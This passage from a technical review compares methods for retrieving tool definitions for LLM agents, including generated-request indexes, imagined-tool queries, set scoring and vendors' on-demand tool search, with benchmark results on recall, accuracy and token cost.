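*Toollery* (Tian and Guan, 2026) changes the index but not the retriever. For each tool, an LLM reads the definition and writes three requests that would call for the tool, without copying the definition's wording. The method then removes vague requests by showing an LLM each request with the right tool and eight random ones, and keeping the request only if the LLM picks the right tool. The index contains the remaining requests, usually alongside the definitions, but the agent's model still sees only the original definitions.

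The next table adds one generated request to each tool's text in the lunch example and calculates the BM25 scores again.

| Tool | Generated request | New BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| `send_message` (needed) | Let Sam know I'm running late. | 3.08 |
| `update_event` (needed) | Move Friday's team lunch to 1 pm. | 1.90 |
| `move_file` | Put this invoice in the tax folder. | 1.52 |
| `search_restaurants` | Where can we get lunch near the office? | 1.43 |
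| `create_event` | Put dinner with Ana on Friday. | 0 |
| `get_forecast` | Will it rain in Lima tomorrow? | 0 |

Both needed tools now rank above the rest, but this depends on which requests the LLM happens to write. If the request for `update_event` had been "Move my dentist appointment to 3 pm", the tool would have scored 0.98 and ranked fourth. Writing several requests per tool makes a useful match more likely.

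Tian and Guan tested the method on three libraries. The first has about 79,000 skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load much as it loads tools. The second has 220 tools for an in-car assistant, and every request needs two or three of them. The third has 457 tools from the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL), and every request in the test needs one of them. The table shows recall at 10.

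| Library | Text in the index | BM25 (%) | Embeddings (%) | Merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Definitions | 57.1 | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| | Generated requests | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| | Both | 94.2 | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| Car assistant | Definitions | 54.5 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| | Generated requests | 67.0 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| | Both | 68.4 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| BFCL | Definitions | 93.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| | Generated requests | 82.2 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
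| | Both | 94.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

With BM25, recall on skills rose from 57.1 to 94.2 percent and full coverage from 41.3 to 85.3 percent. A retriever and reranker built for this benchmark reached a recall of only 70.4 percent. The test has only 75 requests, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in full coverage is 34 to 55 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how far the result applies to tools, because skills are longer and describe whole procedures.

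The car assistant test was larger, with 3,396 real requests. Adding generated requests raised BM25's recall by 14 points, but merging BM25 with embeddings gave the same improvement without them. Adding generated requests to the merged system raised recall by only another 2 points, to 70.9 percent, and full coverage from 37.1 to 40.5 percent. A developer who uses only BM25 might try adding embeddings first, since that needs no LLM to write and check requests.

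On BFCL, adding generated requests to the tool definitions made almost no difference. It raised the share of needed tools that embeddings found from 97.6 to 98.0 percent. In another part of the benchmark, with 443 tools, embeddings found every needed tool with or without the generated requests. The final model's accuracy also didn't change significantly. Indexing only the generated requests made retrieval worse, probably because BFCL's requests already resemble its definitions, and replacing the definitions removes useful words.

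*Re-Invoke* (2024) added generated requests to each tool's text before Toollery did. In the car assistant test, Toollery had a recall of 68.4 percent with three requests per tool, compared with 59.3 percent for Re-Invoke with ten. However, Tian and Guan rebuilt only part of Re-Invoke and left out its step for interpreting the user's request, so the comparison doesn't show which full system is better.

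Preparing an index of 78,361 skills cost about $169 in LLM fees. The cost is small, but developers have to repeat the process for every new tool. If they forget, the new tool may be harder to find than if none of the tools had been prepared. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) found that adding example requests to some tools lowers the ranking of tools without them. This could easily happen when a user connects a new MCP server to an agent whose older tools already have generated requests.

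### Searching with an imagined tool

ToolDreamer, by Sengupta and colleagues, does the opposite and rewrites the request to resemble a tool definition. Someone planning a barbecue may need a weather forecast without mentioning the weather, a connection that an LLM can make but a retriever that compares texts may miss. Before the search, GPT-4.1 reads the request and writes a name and description for each tool that might help, along with its reasons. It doesn't see the library, so the tools it describes may not exist.

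The retriever runs a separate search for each imagined tool and merges the results with reciprocal rank fusion. For the lunch request, the LLM might describe one tool that changes the time of a calendar event and another that sends someone a message. Each description is close to a real definition, and the words about lunch no longer dilute the search for a messaging tool.

The table shows recall at 10 on ToolRet, averaged over the three groups of tools.

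| Retriever | Request only (%) | Imagined tools only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.7 | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B embeddings | 48.7 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for each kind of search | 50.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |

For the last row, Sengupta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write descriptions of hypothetical tools for about 5,000 training requests, then paired each description with the most similar tool the request needed. Training the retriever on these pairs added about 2 points to the recall of the combined search. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the hypothetical descriptions, which work with an ordinary retriever. These scores aren't comparable with those from the full benchmark, because each search covered only one of the three groups.

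Keeping the original request in the search query improves the ranking. With imagined tools alone, BM25 found more of the needed tools but hardly ranked them any better, and its nDCG rose only from 29.6 to 30.0. Including the request raised nDCG to 33.8. A wrong guess about the tool can misdirect the search, and including the user's own words reduces the effect of that error.

The extra step slows retrieval. For one sample request, an ordinary search took about 0.04 seconds, while ToolDreamer took about 3 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 8.5 seconds with Qwen3-32B on a single graphics processor. The researchers consider this acceptable because most requests in practice won't need tools, but an application that runs the retriever before every request would delay those requests too. Toollery does its LLM work in advance, so it better suits an assistant that has to respond quickly.

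A stronger final ranking helped about as much as the imagined tools. When GPT-4.1 chose the top ten from the merged candidates, recall with the trained retriever rose from 54.3 to 57.7 percent, though this required another LLM call. ToolDreamer searches only once, before the agent starts, whereas other systems let the model search again partway through a task if the first results are poor.

### Scoring tools as a set

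The methods above score each tool on its own, even if they run several searches. This can fill a shortlist with several tools for one part of a task. Hong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to fly from Chicago to Tokyo, book a hotel, check the weather and convert a budget into yen. An embedding model scores the six candidates as follows:

| Tool | Score | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.92 | Yes |
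| CheapFlight | 0.89 | No |
| FlightTracker | 0.87 | No |
| Hotel | 0.80 | Yes |
| Weather | 0.55 | Yes |
| Currency | 0.32 | Yes |

The top four include three flight tools and no tool for the weather or the currency. Once Flight is on the list, CheapFlight adds almost nothing, but its score doesn't reflect this.

Their method, HYSET, scores whole sets. In an ordinary graph, an edge connects two items, while a *hyperedge* can connect any number, so the paper treats each set of tools used together as a hyperedge. For a request *x* and a set *E* of *m* tools, the score is

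*F*(*x*, *E*) = Σ *zᵢ*ᵀ*Mₘzⱼ* + Σ *αᵢℓ*(*x*, *tᵢ*)

The left sum runs over all pairs of tools in the set. Each tool *tᵢ* has a learned vector *zᵢ*, and *Mₘ* is a learned matrix that makes a pair's value high if the two tools work well together in sets of size *m*. The right sum is a weighted average of each tool's relevance to the request, with weights *αᵢ* that add up to 1.

The matrix depends on the size of the set because some combinations make sense only in larger tasks. In ToolBench, a weather tool and a currency converter appear together in 0.4 percent of two-tool sets but in 23 percent of four-tool sets. Using a single matrix for all sizes lowered full coverage at five tools from 77.6 to 73.7 percent.

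Scoring every set of tools in a library of 13,860 APIs would take far too long, so HYSET first picks the 15 most relevant tools and adds five that go well with them. It then scores all 21,699 sets of one to five tools that these 20 can form, and returns the highest-scoring one. The search takes 12.4 milliseconds, about twice as long as a plain embedding search.

The table shows results on 600 ToolBench requests. ToolGen is an LLM trained to write the names of the needed tools one after another.

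| Method | Recall at 5 (%) | Full coverage at 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ToolGen | 81.4 | 70.0 |
| HYSET | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| HYSET without execution feedback | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| HYSET without the pair scores | 72.0 | 67.4 |

A version with a larger embedding model reached 88.6 percent recall and 78.1 percent full coverage. The comparison between HYSET and ToolGen isn't quite fair, since HYSET also learned from feedback on whether an agent could complete tasks with the tools HYSET chose. Without that feedback, its recall is almost the same as ToolGen's, but its full coverage is still 7 points higher, meaning it more often finds all the tools a task needs.

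HYSET needs a lot of training data. Hong and colleagues had about 200,000 requests labeled with the tools they need, and a company that has just connected a dozen MCP servers won't have that. Full coverage also fell to 70.7 percent for tools absent from training and 65.3 percent for new categories of tools. Zhu and colleagues point out that benchmark builders usually pick a group of tools first and then have an LLM write a request that needs them. A retriever trained on such data may learn the builders' groupings, which may differ from how real users combine tools.

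A simpler way to cover several needs is to split the request into parts and search for each one separately. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on ToolRet's requests, full coverage with Tool-Embed-4B rose from 54 to 66 percent, counting equivalent tools as correct. The 66 percent is an upper limit because the LLM that split the requests could see which tools were correct. Even with that help, full coverage for customized apps fell from 50 to 46 percent.

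## How do current agents load tool definitions on demand?

Many current agents keep most tool definitions out of the context and give the model a search tool instead. When the model needs a tool, it writes a query, and the software adds the few best-matching definitions to the end of the context. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI both work this way by default. The weak point is the search, which missed the needed tool in a third or more of cases in published tests, although two of those tests come from companies that sell alternatives.

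### Searching before the task or during it

A retriever that runs before the task searches once, usually with the user's words. With tool search, the model writes the query, so it can rephrase the request in words likely to appear in tool definitions. For "Move my lunch with Priya to noon and let her know," BM25 gave both needed tools a score of zero. A model might instead search for "change calendar event time," and all four words appear in the description of `update_event`.

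A model that searches for tools during a task can also use what has happened so far, whereas ToolDreamer generates hypothetical tool descriptions before the task starts. If the chat service reports that Priya has no account, the model can look for an email tool, which a search before the task had little reason to include.

However, each search adds a round trip to the model. The model may also fail to search for a tool it needs and tell the user, for example, that it can't send messages when a messaging tool is available but not loaded. Microsoft therefore advises developers to instruct the agent to search before concluding that a capability is missing.

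### A tool search, step by step

Here is how the lunch request would work with Anthropic's tool search, using the same six invented tools:

1. The application sends the request, a search tool and all six definitions, each marked `defer_loading: true`. Anthropic's servers keep the marked definitions out of the context, so the model sees only the search tool and the request.
2. The model writes a search, such as `event|message`. This is a regular expression, a pattern that here matches any text containing either word.
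3. The servers compare the pattern with each tool's name and description, and with the names and descriptions of its arguments. It matches `update_event`, `create_event` and `send_message`.
4. The servers add references to those three tools to the conversation and replace each reference with the full definition before the model reads on.
5. The model calls `update_event`, and the application runs it and returns the result.
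6. The application's next request contains the same six definitions and the conversation so far. The servers expand the references again, so the model can call `send_message` without another search.

Deferred loading reduces the number of definitions in the model's context, but the application still sends all of them with every request because the servers need them for the search.

Anthropic also offers a BM25 version, in which the model writes ordinary words instead of a pattern. Both versions return up to five tools by default, and the model can ask for more. One request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list, and the model has to try other words. Developers can supply their own search, such as one that uses embeddings to match by meaning, and return references in the same format.

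### What the model sees before it searches

In Anthropic's design, the context initially contains nothing about the deferred tools. Anthropic suggests adding a line to the system prompt that names the kinds of tools available, such as tools for Slack and GitHub, so that the model doesn't have to guess what the library contains.

OpenAI's *Tool search*, which works with GPT-5.4 and later models, starts with a compact index. For a single deferred function, the model still sees the name and description, so the search mostly adds the parameter schema. Developers can hide more by grouping functions into a namespace, which has its own name and description. The model then sees only those until it loads functions from the group. MCP servers work the same way.

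How much this saves depends on how the tools are grouped. In the `get_forecast` definition from the first section, the name and description take up about 20 of the 80 tokens. The table shows how many tokens a library of 1,000 such tools would add to the context before any search, if a namespace's name and description also take 20 tokens.

| Arrangement | Tokens before any search |
|---|---|
| Full definitions | 80,000 |
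| Each function deferred separately | 20,000 |
| 125 namespaces of eight functions | 2,500 |
| No index | 0, plus the search tool |

OpenAI recommends grouping functions into namespaces or MCP servers rather than deferring each one separately, partly because it has mainly trained its models to search those groups. It also advises keeping each namespace to fewer than 10 functions.

Grouping tools helps only if the model can pick the right group to open. In a post about an earlier grouping method in Copilot, GitHub describes a user who asks Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into the development branch. The model often opened the search, documentation and local Git groups, in that order, before it found the merge tool in the GitHub group. Every wrong guess added a round trip and caused a prompt cache miss. Amazon's Prime Video also assigns tools to categories, and its engineers told the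 Agentic AI Foundation that agents struggle to pick the right one when categories multiply or definitions overlap.

Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a third design, for its Foundry platform. The model sees two fixed tools. It finds a definition with `tool_search`, then passes the tool's name and arguments to `call_tool`, which is necessary because agent software often blocks calls to tools that weren't in the original list. This design works with any model that can call tools, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have each built their version into their own service.

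The Model Context Protocol's advice for agent developers is to split the search into two steps. The first step returns only names and short descriptions, and the model then requests the full definition of the tool it selects. In the lunch example, the model would never have to read the parameters of `create_event`. The extra step helps when definitions are long and searches return many similar tools that the model doesn't need, but it adds another round trip for each tool.

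### Why new definitions go at the end

When an agent loads a tool definition mid-conversation, adding it at the end of the prompt keeps the cache valid, because each cached state depends only on the text up to that point. Inserting the definition at the front changes the text that every later state depends on, so the model has to process the whole conversation again.

Suppose a conversation has *P* cached tokens and a search brings in *d* tokens of definitions. With the same cache prices as before, *w* for writing and *c* for reading, the next request costs

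- *w*(*P* + *d*) if the definitions go at the front;
- *cP* + *wd* if they go at the end.

The difference is (*w* − *c*)*P*, so it grows with the length of the conversation and doesn't depend on how many definitions the search adds. With 40,000 cached tokens, 3,000 tokens of definitions, *w* = 1.25 and *c* = 0.1, the request costs as much as 53,750 ordinary input tokens in the first case and 7,750 in the second.

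OpenAI and Anthropic preserve the cache by adding the definitions at the end of the context. Microsoft's `call_tool` also preserves it, because the tool list at the front always contains the same two tools and the definitions arrive as search results.

The disadvantage is that loaded definitions accumulate. A model that makes ten searches and gets five tools from each ends up with 50 definitions in its context. OpenAI warns that removing one breaks the cache from that point on.

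Search is also of little use for tools that an agent uses all the time. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded from the start. Microsoft's system automatically picks which tools to keep loaded based on each user's past use, and developers can add others, such as a tool for checking company policy.

### Current defaults

Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* describes the defaults in the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code. Tool search is on unless the model or hosting service doesn't support it, or the application sends its requests through another company's server. The agent starts with core tools for tasks such as reading and editing files, plus a summary of the available tools. Each search loads up to five more tools. These stay in context until the software compacts the conversation by replacing older messages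 with a summary, after which the model has to search for them again.

The optional `auto` setting turns on search only when deferrable definitions reach 10 percent of the context window. The five servers in Anthropic's count have 55,000 tokens of definitions, which would pass that threshold in a 200,000-token window but not in a million-token one. The Model Context Protocol's guidance gives 1 to 5 percent as an example threshold, or 10,000 to 50,000 tokens in a million-token window.

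Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, also uses tool search by default, but it decides when to search based on the number of tools rather than tokens. According to GitHub's documentation, it loads all tool definitions when there are fewer than about 30 tools. Above that number, it loads only its built-in tools and lets the model search for the rest. Once found, a tool stays loaded until the conversation ends.

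Copilot CLI loads tool definitions on demand with GPT-5.4 and later and with most recent Claude models, but not with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line. Anthropic itself supports tool search on Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the exclusion is GitHub's choice. Users can exempt an MCP server from deferral. When a custom agent lists its tools by name, Copilot CLI loads all of them at the start unless the developer says otherwise.

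### What the July 2026 MCP specification allows

The Model Context Protocol specification released on July 28, 2026 does not allow a server to defer tool definitions by starting with a short tool list and lengthening it when the agent asks for a category. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. It may still change over time, and it may depend on the authorization sent with a request, so that users see only the tools they have permission to use.

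Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) connects the new rule to the removal of sessions, which earlier versions used to link one request to the next. Without a session, a server has no standard way to record that an agent has opened the calendar category.

A server can notify agents when its tool list changes, but Prime Video's engineers found that not every agent program handles the notification correctly. They could rely on the notification only because they control their own agent programs.

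Two ways of deferring tools remain. The agent's software can fetch the complete list and decide what to show the model, as Claude Code does, or the server can offer a fixed search tool and a fixed calling tool, as Foundry does. Foundry also adds the tools each user uses most to the list. This probably falls under the specification's exception for authorization, though the example given there is about permissions, not habits.

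The new version also requires every tool list to include how long an agent program may reuse it before fetching it again. This reduces the number of requests to the server but doesn't directly change how many tokens the model reads.

### Does the search find the tool?

Microsoft tested its search on ToolRet, the benchmark with more than 43,000 tools. The table shows recall at 10. Microsoft took the scores for the other two methods from earlier published results.

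| Method | Web APIs (%) | Code functions (%) | Customized apps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool search | 46.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| BM25 | 24.6 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Reranker (BGE-reranker-v2-gemma) | 45.9 | 38.2 | 49.4 |

Microsoft's search matches words, much as BM25 does, and needs no GPU. In two of the three groups, it does as well as the reranker, which needs far more computation. Its lead over BM25 may come largely from the text it indexes, which includes the names and descriptions of arguments. When Zhu and colleagues gave plain BM25 longer tool texts, it found every needed tool for 40 percent of nearly the same requests, so its recall was at least 40 percent, close to Microsoft's average of 42 percent.

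More than half of the needed tools were still missing from the top ten search results. But the test used each user's request as the query, so it measures the search engine without the model's help. A model that writes its own queries and searches again after a miss might find more. ToolRet also often accepts only one of several equivalent tools.

On the same benchmark, Microsoft found that the search saved more than 60 percent of tokens with 50 tools and more than 97 percent with 1,000, compared with showing the model the full list.

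Many of the misses came from descriptions written in developers' vocabulary. A tool named `execute_query` may suit a request for "analytics" or a "dashboard", but its description may contain neither word. Foundry lets developers add such words to text used only for search. With these additions, the search found the right tool about 56 percent more often, and the agent's accuracy rose by about 55 percent, to within about 4 percent of its accuracy with the full library. If these are relative changes, the agent had about 62 percent of its full-library accuracy before the additions (0.96/1.55). Microsoft doesn't describe the tasks, and the gain would be smaller in practice if the added words came from the test requests.

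Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure for agents, tested Anthropic's tool search soon after its release. *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened* (Gustin, 2025) reports the results of 25 simple requests over a library of 4,027 tools. The regular-expression version found the expected tool for 14 requests (56%), and the BM25 version for 16 (64%). The test didn't check whether Claude would then choose the tool or fill in its arguments correctly.

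With 25 requests, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 37 to 73 percent for regular expressions and from 45 to 80 percent for BM25, so the test can't show which version is better. Some of the misses may be scoring errors. In one, Arcade expected `Youtube_SearchVideos` and the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos`, which sounds like the same function. Other misses are harder to explain this way, such as a request to post a message to Slack that didn't return `Slack_SendMessage`.

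Stacklok, which sells a competing search product, reports a wider gap. In its tests, Anthropic's search found the right tool 48 percent of the time, while Stacklok's, which combines BM25 with embeddings, found it 98 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked the right tool in 34 percent of cases with Anthropic's search and 94 percent with Stacklok's.

Stacklok attributes the difference to retrieval, but its figures suggest that something else contributed. If the figures all describe the same runs, Claude chose the correct tool about 71 percent of the time when Anthropic's search had found it, and 96 percent of the time when Stacklok's had. Perhaps Anthropic's search returned more tools that resembled each other.

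A larger tool library alone makes the search harder. Ng, in *Your agent can't find the tool it needs*, rebuilt the BM25 version and tested it at Anthropic's limit of 10,000 tools. The top five results lacked a correct tool more than 40 percent of the time. Ng tested one developer's imitation of the product, but the result is consistent with Arcade's.

These tests give good reason to expect frequent misses when a word-matching search covers a library of thousands of tools. They are weak evidence about a library of 60 tools, where five results cover a much larger share. Arcade's and Stacklok's figures also describe models from late 2025 or earlier, and newer models may write better queries.

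### Training a model to search

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search through about 16,000 tools. A model could search up to eight times, with five results each time, and then had to name the tools the task needed. The table compares this with a single retrieval before the model starts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of chosen tools that were needed. An exact match means the model chose all the needed tools and no others.

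| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 (%) | Exact match (%) | Qwen3-4B, F1 (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, untrained model | 19.4 | 7.5 | 38.7 | 22.0 |
| One retrieval, trained model | 44.1 | 25.0 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Several searches, untrained model | 9.8 | 4.6 | 40.8 | 16.9 |
| Several searches, ToolSearcher | 51.3 | 27.8 | 53.1 | 31.6 |

Letting an untrained model run its own searches didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5 7B did only half as well this way as with a single retrieval. Its searches found 72 percent of the needed tools, but its final answer included only 11 percent, so it mostly failed at picking the right tools from the results. After training, its searches found slightly fewer of the needed tools, 68 percent, but its final answer included 51 percent.

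The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Rewarding only a correct final answer gives the model little information about which of its searches helped. ToolSearcher rewards a search if it finds a needed tool for the first time, by an amount that depends on how other attempts at the same task went:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is 1 if the attempt found the tool and 0 if it didn't. The mean and standard deviation cover all five attempts at the task. If only one attempt finds the tool, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the successful search gets a reward of 2. If four attempts find it, each successful search gets 0.5. If all five find it, the reward is zero, because the model has nothing left to learn about finding that tool.

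The method also rewards the final choice only when the searches returned every needed tool, so the model doesn't learn to guess names it hasn't seen. In the first part of training, each search covers only one category, such as sports or finance, which fills the results with similar tools that the model has to tell apart.

Without the reward for individual searches, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 51.3 to 39.4 percent, and its average number of searches fell from four to two. But GDPO, a general reinforcement learning method that the researchers also tried, reached 49.6 percent. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore comes from reinforcement learning itself, and less than 2 points from the features specific to ToolSearcher.

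The training carried over to AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with 457 functions. The trained models chose the functions, and GPT-5 mini wrote the code to use them. The share of completed tasks rose from 13 to 33 percent with Qwen2.5 7B and from 15 to 37 percent with Qwen3-4B.

Larger models need this training less. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 56.9 percent without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the most exact matches with the reference tools, at 38.8 percent. So even the best models missed a needed tool or added an unneeded one for most requests. Some of those choices would probably have worked, because the library contains many similar tools and Dai and colleagues compared each choice with a fixed reference set.

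### How long should a description be?

With tool search, a description has to help the search engine find the tool and then help the model use it. A longer description gives the search more to match but also takes up more context. In Anthropic's design, it takes up no context until a search finds the tool. In OpenAI's, the description of a function deferred on its own is in the context from the start, so OpenAI recommends short descriptions for namespaces and more detail in the functions inside them.

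Most tool descriptions today are too thin. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three LLMs grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. They found at least one flaw in 97.1 percent of them, and 56 percent didn't make the tool's purpose clear. Companies' official servers did no better than volunteers'. The entire description of one PayPal tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

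The researchers then used an LLM to write fuller descriptions for the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks. The new descriptions covered each tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations and parameters, and included examples from real calls.

| Model | Success, original (%) | Success, fuller (%) | Steps, original | Steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
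| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9 | 26.0 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67 percent. Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. More steps mean more requests, and each request includes the longer descriptions, so total token use can rise by much more than the length of the added text.

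The increase in steps is less certain than the gain in success. To save money, Hasan and colleagues took the original scores of the first three models from the earlier MCP-Universe paper, so differences between the two studies' setups could explain part of the increase. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, which took 26 percent fewer steps with the fuller descriptions. That may be because its smaller context required shorter descriptions than the other models had, without parameter explanations or examples.

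Shorter versions of the new tool descriptions often worked about as well as the full ones. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40 percent of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5 percent with the full new ones and 67.5 percent with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines for a stock-price tool included a useful warning to set the end date one day late, while its limitations included a vague remark about a contradiction. On navigation tasks, however, the same model succeeded 31 percent of the time with the full new descriptions and 20 percent with only the purpose and guidelines.

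Across the five combinations of model and subject that Hasan and colleagues examined, the best short version for each solved 61 of 192 tasks in total, and the full version solved 57. This comparison favors the short versions because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results. No single short version was best in all five combinations. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any combination, but each had only 19 to 55 tasks, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

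Which details help also depends on the request. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found that a correct account of what a tool does matters most when a request is vague. Complete information matters more as the request gets more specific. If a user asks an agent to "check the stock", the description has to make the tool's purpose clear. If the user asks for last March's closing prices, it also has to give the date format.

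## How much does showing only the needed tools improve accuracy and cost?

Showing only the needed tools reliably saves tokens, but it improves accuracy mainly for weaker models. Tian and Guan found that shortlisting ten tools from a library of 457 raised Qwen3-4B's score from 25 to 84 percent, but DeepSeek V3.2's only from 77 to 83 percent. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that OpenAI's model did equally well with and without tool search. When tool definitions are cached, showing fewer of them saves much less money, but it still frees space in the context.

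### RAG-MCP and its stress test

A larger claim, that selection can triple accuracy, comes from RAG-MCP, a 2025 retrieval method. Its developers gave Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, web-search tasks from the MCPBench benchmark. They varied which MCP servers' descriptions the model saw and counted how often it picked the right server.

| Descriptions shown | Right server (%) | Prompt tokens | Output tokens |
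|---|---|---|---|
| All servers | 13.6 | 2,134 | 162 |
| Servers that share keywords with the task | 18.2 | 1,646 | 24 |
| Only the top result of a search by meaning | 43.1 | 1,084 | 78 |

The last row mostly measures the retriever. The prompt contains only one server, so the model fails whenever the retriever ranks the wrong one first. *MCP-Zero* (2025) also describes the method as matching a request to a whole server and then showing the model all of that server's tools.

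The first row is harder to explain. The prompts with all servers averaged only 2,134 tokens, enough for about 14 definitions of 150 tokens each. Several models in LongFuncEval scored over 90 percent with about 50 tools, so a list this short shouldn't reduce a capable model's accuracy to 13.6 percent. The reason may be that similar servers competed, since many public servers offer web search and only one counted as correct. The researchers describe 20 trials per method, but the published averages must cover more, because 20 trials can only give multiples of 5 percent. The tripling is therefore weak evidence about large libraries.

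The same researchers ran a stress test on 20 web-search tasks with between 1 and 11,100 servers. The model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the right server was among the first 30. Results were mixed from position 31 to 70, and the model mostly failed beyond about position 100.

It isn't clear whether this stress test gave the model the full library or a shortlist. As the setup is described, the model reads every server's description, which is full-library prompting. But the researchers attribute the failures to falling retrieval precision, which makes sense only if a retriever had shortened the list first. The largest setting is very unlikely to have been full-library prompting, since 11,100 definitions of 150 tokens each would total about 1.7 million tokens. The test therefore doesn't show how a model handles a long list, and it doesn't compare the full library with a shortlist.

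### A ten-tool shortlist against 457 tools

Tian and Guan's end-to-end test of Toollery uses 1,053 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. A call counts as correct only if the function and its arguments pass the benchmark's checker.

| Definitions shown | Model | Input tokens | Seconds | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 457 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 84,100 | 11.8 | 77.0 |
| Ten, from an index of definitions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,700 | 2.8 | 83.4 |
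| Ten, from Toollery's index | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,100 | 1.6 | 83.7 |

The token counts can be compared across all three rows, but the scores and times can't, because the first row uses an older model than the other two. The gain of 6.7 points could come from the shortlist, the newer model or both. The last two rows use the same model, and their scores are almost equal.

An appendix tests the same model with the whole library and with Toollery's ten tools, using libraries of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct calls in each condition.

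| Model | 20 tools, all | 20 tools, ten shown | 100 tools, all | 100 tools, ten shown | 457 tools, all | 457 tools, ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.0 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 24.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 98.5 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 38.5 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 91.5 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

With 20 tools, the shortlist made little difference to three of the four models. With 457, it raised every model's score, by 41 and 59 points for the two small models and by 6 and 7.5 for the two large ones. The small models may also have struggled because the full library was too long for them. It takes up 84,000 tokens, and in ToolDreamer's tests Qwen3 was limited to 32,000. Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 percent when all 457 definitions were in ordinary prompt text, but 60 percent when they were passed through the function-calling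 interface.

The gains for the larger models are less certain, because the scores also vary for other reasons. When the library has ten tools or fewer, a ten-tool shortlist includes them all, so both conditions should give the same result. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3.5 points higher with Toollery on these requests, and 11.5 points higher on another part of the benchmark. Chance or the order of the tools must account for that. The scores for the full library vary in smaller increments, which suggests that they are based on more trials, but a 6-point gain is still within the range of these unexplained differences.

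Tian and Guan also replayed requests from the benchmark to measure costs. They apparently used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since the bills match its prices. In three replays, showing ten tools instead of the full library of 443 to 457 raised the share of correct calls by 2.0, 4.6 and 5.3 percentage points. So the newer model also seems to benefit, though slightly less than the mismatched table suggests.

### Anthropic's gains and OpenAI's tie

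When Anthropic introduced tool search in November 2025, it reported that scores on what it calls MCP evaluations with large tool libraries rose from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark, with 36 MCP servers connected. One mode gave the model every function from the start, and the other put all the servers behind tool search. Tool search reduced total token use by 47 percent with the same accuracy.

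Anthropic reports an 85 percent reduction, but it counts different tokens than OpenAI does. Anthropic counts the tokens in context at the start of a task, which fall from about 77,000 to 8,700. OpenAI counts all tokens used over whole tasks, including tool results and the model's output, which tool search doesn't shorten. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's 47 percent applies to that test, not to GPT-5.4's token use in general.

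### Why one company found a gain and the other didn't

Model strength probably explains part of the difference. A model that rarely picks the wrong tool from the full library has little to gain from a shorter list. In GatewayBench, 500 unrelated tools had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4. Anthropic's figures also fit this explanation, since Opus 4 gained 25 points from tool search and the newer Opus 4.5 gained 8.6. Tool search eliminated a similar share of each model's failures, 49 percent for Opus 4 and 42 percent for Opus 4.5, so the stronger model gained fewer points mainly because it had fewer failures to eliminate.

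Stacklok found the same pattern with its own search product. The share of correct tool choices rose from 38 to 69.4 percent for gpt-oss-20B and from 83.2 to 92.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 94.6 to 93.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Because Stacklok sells the product, the gains are less credible than the small loss for the strongest model.

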